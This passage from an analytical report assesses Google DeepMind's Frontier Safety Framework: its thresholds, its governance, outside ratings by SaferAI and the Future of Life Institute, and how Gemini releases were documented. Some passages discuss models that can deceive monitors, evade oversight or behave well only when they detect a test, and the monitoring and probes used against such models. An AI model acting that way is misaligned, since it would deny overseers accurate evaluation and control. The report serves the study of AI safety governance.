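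The TCLs have more effect on procedure, because a model that reaches one must have a residual risk assessment before release. One TCL covers CBRN weapons and uses nearly the same words as the corresponding CCL, except that the harm is "significant but not severe". The newsletter's author points out that the company does not explain how it tells the two apart. This matters because a model needs a safety case at the CCL but not at the TCL.

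The other TCL, Stealth and Situational Awareness, has almost the same wording as the first misalignment CCL in version 3.0. Google DeepMind has moved this capability from a category for severe harm to one for lesser harm, but has added acceptance criteria and periodic risk assessments that cover high-risk internal uses. This is probably a gain, since the earlier CCL was illustrative and required no action. Google DeepMind has also removed the second misalignment CCL, which covered models that can undermine control even under monitoring. Misalignment is now in the same domain as machine learning research, so the next thresholds a stealthy model could reach are those for accelerating or automating AI development. A model might become able to deceive its monitors well before it could do either.

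A model at the stealth TCL can pass if the company judges either that its safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable or that the model is "very unlikely to possess the propensities" that would make it dangerous. The second judgement is hard to make about a model that is good at evading oversight, because it may behave well only when it detects a test. The newsletter's author considers this the most important TCL to get right, but finds its definition vague, with no indication of which tests would show that a model has reached it.

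Google DeepMind also replaced the term "large scale" internal deployments with "high-risk" ones, such as using a model to build internal security systems or automate AI research. The new term targets risk better, since a single model with broad permissions may be more dangerous than thousands of copies that summarise documents. The company may now skip the full capability assessment before low-risk external deployments, such as a release to a few trusted testers, if the governance function finds the remaining risk acceptable. In version 3.0, the company said it would update the Framework at least once a year, but it now says it will review it.

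The governance section is three sentences long. The company writes that it has a comprehensive internal structure, clearly allocated responsibilities, and reviews with escalation procedures. The newsletter's author calls this "thin" because the company does not say there who makes which decision, who can block a deployment, or what happens when internal teams disagree. Version 2.0 was more informative. It named three councils that might approve a response plan and assigned one of them, the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, to periodically review how the Framework was working in practice. Neither later version names any of the three councils.

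## How outside raters and Google's model releases test the claims

In August 2024 Dragan and her colleagues argued that what matters is whether the safety work gets done, not whether the company has promised it. Outside raters mostly cannot check whether the work gets done, but they can read what Google publishes. Two non-profits, SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute, have graded that published material more than once.

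### SaferAI's scores

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is SaferAI's most detailed assessment. It covers the twelve companies that published a framework after the Seoul summit. Its 65 criteria come from risk management in established high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power, not from the Seoul clauses. Each criterion gets a score from 0% (absent from the framework) to 100% (exemplary), and a company that writes "we may consider" scores lower than one that writes "we will".

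Google DeepMind scored 20%, fifth of the twelve, behind Anthropic (34%), OpenAI (33%), the Emirati company G42 (24%) and Meta (21%). The researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework. They finished before Google released version 3.1 of its Framework.

| Part of the assessment | Google DeepMind | Median company | Best company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 22% | 16% | 32% |
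| Analysing risks and setting thresholds | 21% | 17% | 28% |
| Treating risks | 27% | 21% | 41% |
| Governance | 11% | 20% | 49% |

Meta scored higher than Google on every part except the treatment of risks, and its widest lead was on analysing risks and setting thresholds, where it scored 27%. Since the four parts count equally, Google would have scored about 22.5% overall and placed fourth with a median score for governance. But Stelling and colleagues found that Google was the only company to include all four of the risk domains they looked for.

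The totals are low partly because no AI company has tried to meet the standard in full. A company that adopted the best provision any rival has on each criterion would score only 51%. That is a fairer target than 100%, since AI companies have already written every provision it requires. Google's score is less than half of that 51%.

SaferAI had also given Google 20% in July 2025, a lower rating than in its first edition in October 2024, when Google ranked second. The lower rating doesn't show that the Framework got worse, because the first edition covered all of a company's public documents, including its research, while the newer study covers only the framework. Google publishes a great deal of safety research, so the change probably lowered its rating. AI Lab Watch, another scorecard that looks beyond frameworks, gave Google 20% and Meta 5%.

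### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies more broadly. For the newest edition of its *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, its staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, though not every expert graded every domain. The experts could weight the indicators within a domain as they liked. The Institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.0 (A).

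| Edition | Overall grade | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | C- | 1.76 | 3rd of 7 |
| December 2025 | C | 2.08 | 3rd of 8 |
| July 2026 | C | 2.01 | 3rd of 9 |

Google DeepMind ranked ahead of OpenAI in the first edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, in December 2024. OpenAI then overtook it, according to the Institute's *Google DeepMind falls behind OpenAI in latest safety review*, partly by posting its whistleblowing policy and giving the Institute more information. Neither step by itself makes a model safer, but both make the company easier to check. Google improved noticeably between the summer and winter editions of the *AI Safety Index* (2025). Its fall since then is too small to be meaningful, because the Institute also added a reviewer and two indicators, one of them on military work.

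Google's grade for safety frameworks, which is more relevant here than its total, fell from C+ in December to C in July, even though version 3.1 had come out in between. On the Future of Life Institute's scale, a C describes a basic framework that outlines risks and mitigations but "lacks clear thresholds or governance detail". The reviewers liked that Google ties its security levels to RAND's scale, but objected that outsiders can't tell who makes the decisions. One judged that Google had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions. That is a little too strong, because version 1.0 already allowed Google an alternative to pausing, but the reviewer is right that the commitments have weakened.

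Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta drew the same complaint. Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), said the findings suggested that the voluntary system was weakening before governments had a lasting replacement.

The two organisations' assessments are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The Institute used SaferAI's framework grades in July 2025. In 2026 the Institute's own panel did the grading, but the Institute still used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence. Both assessments are good guides to how much Google has written down and how clearly, but they cannot establish whether its tests are good, whether its safeguards work or how well it protects its model weights. A company with strong practices but vague documents would score badly, and one that ignored its own excellent framework would score well.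 Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, and the Institute concedes that it has to assume official reports are truthful.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google's model releases are closer to a test of its conduct, and the record began badly. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025, seven weeks after version 2.0 of the Framework, with no model card. A short card appeared on 16 April and did not mention the Framework. A fuller report followed on 28 April, 34 days after the release. Google said this was because the March model was "experimental". It said it had already tested the model for safety and would publish the documentation when the model became generally available.

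In an open letter to Demis Hassabis at the end of August, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. The campaign group PauseAI organised the letter. The signatories asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety evaluations on a fixed timetable, and to name the outside testers for each release and say when they tested it. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including those made at Seoul, and that its models go through rigorous checks, including testing by the UK AI Security Institute.

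On a literal reading, Google could publish a month late and still keep its promises. Clause I requires companies to assess a model before deployment, which Google said it had done, and the transparency promises in clause VII and the preamble set no date. But this is a poor defence, because publishing is meant to let outsiders check that the assessment happened, and for three weeks they had only Google's word for it.

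Google's explanation relied heavily on the word "experimental", but members of the public could already use the model, so it could cause harm before general availability. The rule about safety cases in version 2.0 had the same weakness. Google closed most of that gap in version 3.0, less than a month after the letter, but it is unclear whether the letter had any influence.

When Google finally reported its Framework tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro, it disclosed that the model had crossed the alert threshold for one of the cyber CCLs, though it had not reached the CCL itself. Google said it had sped up its work on mitigations in response. This is how the Framework is supposed to operate, and a timely report would have been good evidence for Dragan's argument that the work gets done. Because the report was late, Google appeared to be ignoring the Framework.

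### Gemini 3 and 4

Google did better with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, when it published a separate report on the Framework. According to the report, the model had again crossed the cyber alert threshold but had reached no CCL. Shah and Farquhar list some of the research behind the assessment. The testers examined whether the model could reason about its own situation and act stealthily, and whether people could follow its written reasoning. Partner teams contributed methods for testing manipulation and cyber attacks.

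This was more than a model card offers, but it did not immediately become routine. In July 2026 Google DeepMind's page on the Framework still listed only one full safety report, for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had since released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a model card. It told the Future of Life Institute it regarded 3.0 Pro as its last "new" flagship model under the Framework. It also said that it had made very minor changes to 3.1 Pro between the final safety evaluations and the release, and that the model card did not mention them.

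It is reasonable not to repeat a full assessment for every small update, and Shah has defended relying on earlier results where there is a good margin. But Google decides what counts as new, and readers of a short card cannot check whether an update was small. For Gemini 4 Argon, Google again published a full document, the Safety & Security Report of October 2026.

Google's answers to the Institute's survey give the best view of its outside testing. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis among its external experts. It gave testers a version without the safeguards relevant to their subject. This matters because testers might otherwise measure the filters instead of the model. OpenAI and Meta reported going further, by giving testers a model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests.

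Google pays its testers, and says it checks their independence and never makes payment depend on their conclusions. The Institute's reviewers still saw payment as a constraint. That objection seems minor to me, since companies in audited industries normally pay their auditors. A more serious problem is that Google writes the public summary of the testers' findings and has the final say over it. If a tester thought a model was dangerous and Google disagreed, the public might never learn that.

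### Mitigations that came early

The strongest evidence in Google's favour comes from its own staff. Shah and Farquhar wrote in July 2026 that they believe the Framework played a key role in keeping Google aware of severe risks, and particularly in getting it to start mitigations "well in advance of when they would be needed".

Their example is the probe, a small classifier that checks a model's internal activity for signs of misuse while the model runs. Probes are difficult to add to a product on Google's scale because they affect many parts of the system that serves the model. If engineers had started only when a model reached a CCL, Google would have had to delay the release or go ahead without probes. An alert threshold gives engineers time to add them, and the cyber alert for Gemini 2.5 Pro shows that such a warning can come before a model reaches a CCL.

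This claim comes from interested parties, who present it as a belief. They don't say when work on probes began or when Google first needed them, so nobody outside Google can calculate how much time the Framework saved. Google might also have built probes without it, since it has commercial reasons to prevent misuse. Still, the claim is specific and plausible, and a scorecard would miss the kind of benefit it describes. Shah and Farquhar add that most of the work on mitigations is unpublished, which helps explain why Google's reputation among its own safety staff is so much better than its grades.

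### The record against the Seoul clauses

Google easily met the Seoul deadline for publishing a framework, while several other signatories never published one. In the 2026 survey, Google described version 3.1 as "fully implemented", but the Future of Life Institute's own table on Seoul lists implementation as in progress. Google's answer covers the safeguards required by "the risks we have detected", so it does not mean that safeguards for more dangerous models are ready.

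**Thresholds for intolerable risk.** Google has defined thresholds, but outsiders would struggle to tell whether a model had crossed one. Google puts no number on either "severe" or "significant" harm, whereas OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and xAI's framework refers to more than a hundred deaths or over a billion dollars. These figures solve only part of the problem, because they don't specify how capable a model must be to cause that much harm. All twelve companies in SaferAI's study scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Google has kept this promise in form, but it shares the whole industry's weakness in defining thresholds.

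Google has adopted about half of the promise not to deploy or develop. It has a rule on external release, but none that would stop development when mitigations fail. The releases of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro provide little evidence of how firm the release rule is, because neither model reached a Critical Capability Level (CCL), so Google never had to decide whether to launch a model despite a failed safety case.

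Accountability is Google's weakest area in SaferAI's study, and the Institute's reviewers want it to appoint an executive risk officer and commission an independent audit. Google has disclosed slightly more outside the Framework. Google (2026) wrote in its February update on AI responsibility that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases. It also described an AGI Futures Council that includes senior managers and board members of its parent company, Alphabet. It is still unclear whether the forum can refuse a launch against the chief executive's wishes. Shah's account of his own team's advisory role suggests that top leadership makes the final decision.

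Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reported in August 2026 that Google was transferring its 90-person AI responsibility team from DeepMind to its global affairs division, and that the move had raised fears for the team's access and independence. The team is separate from the AGI Safety and Alignment Team, and the transfer affects the Framework only if the transferred staff take part in the reviews.

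Outside pressure may come from the law instead. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. Vague wording now has a legal advantage as well as a practical one. To its credit, Google has kept a single document for its voluntary commitments and legal duties. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomed this, since Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a separate document for regulators.

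Google's record on transparency is mixed but has improved since the spring of 2025. Google has published full reports for some major models, and it described its CCLs in a 2025 submission to the G7's voluntary reporting scheme. The Institute gave it a B- for information sharing in 2026, its best grade in any domain. It is less certain what Google would tell governments. If a model reaches a CCL and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google says only that it will "aim to" share relevant information with the appropriate authorities.

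Google has been weakest at explaining its revisions, though it agreed at Seoul to do so. It announced what it added to versions 2.0 and 3.0, but not that it had dropped the sixfold testing interval or the language about pausing. Stelling and colleagues argue more generally that outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible update from a retreat without a list of changes and the reasons for them.

**Outside involvement.** Under Clause VIII, a company need only explain how outsiders take part, if they do. Google's survey answers explain a fair amount about outsiders' part in testing models, but much less about who outside the company judges whether the Framework is adequate or whether Google follows it, which the clause also covers. The Framework provides for involving external parties "as needed" but, as the newsletter's author points out, does not say when, what they would do or what information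 they would receive. Anthropic has committed to a third-party review, roughly once a year, of whether it followed its own procedures. Google has made no such commitment, though a review of this kind would be the most direct way to find out whether the work is done.
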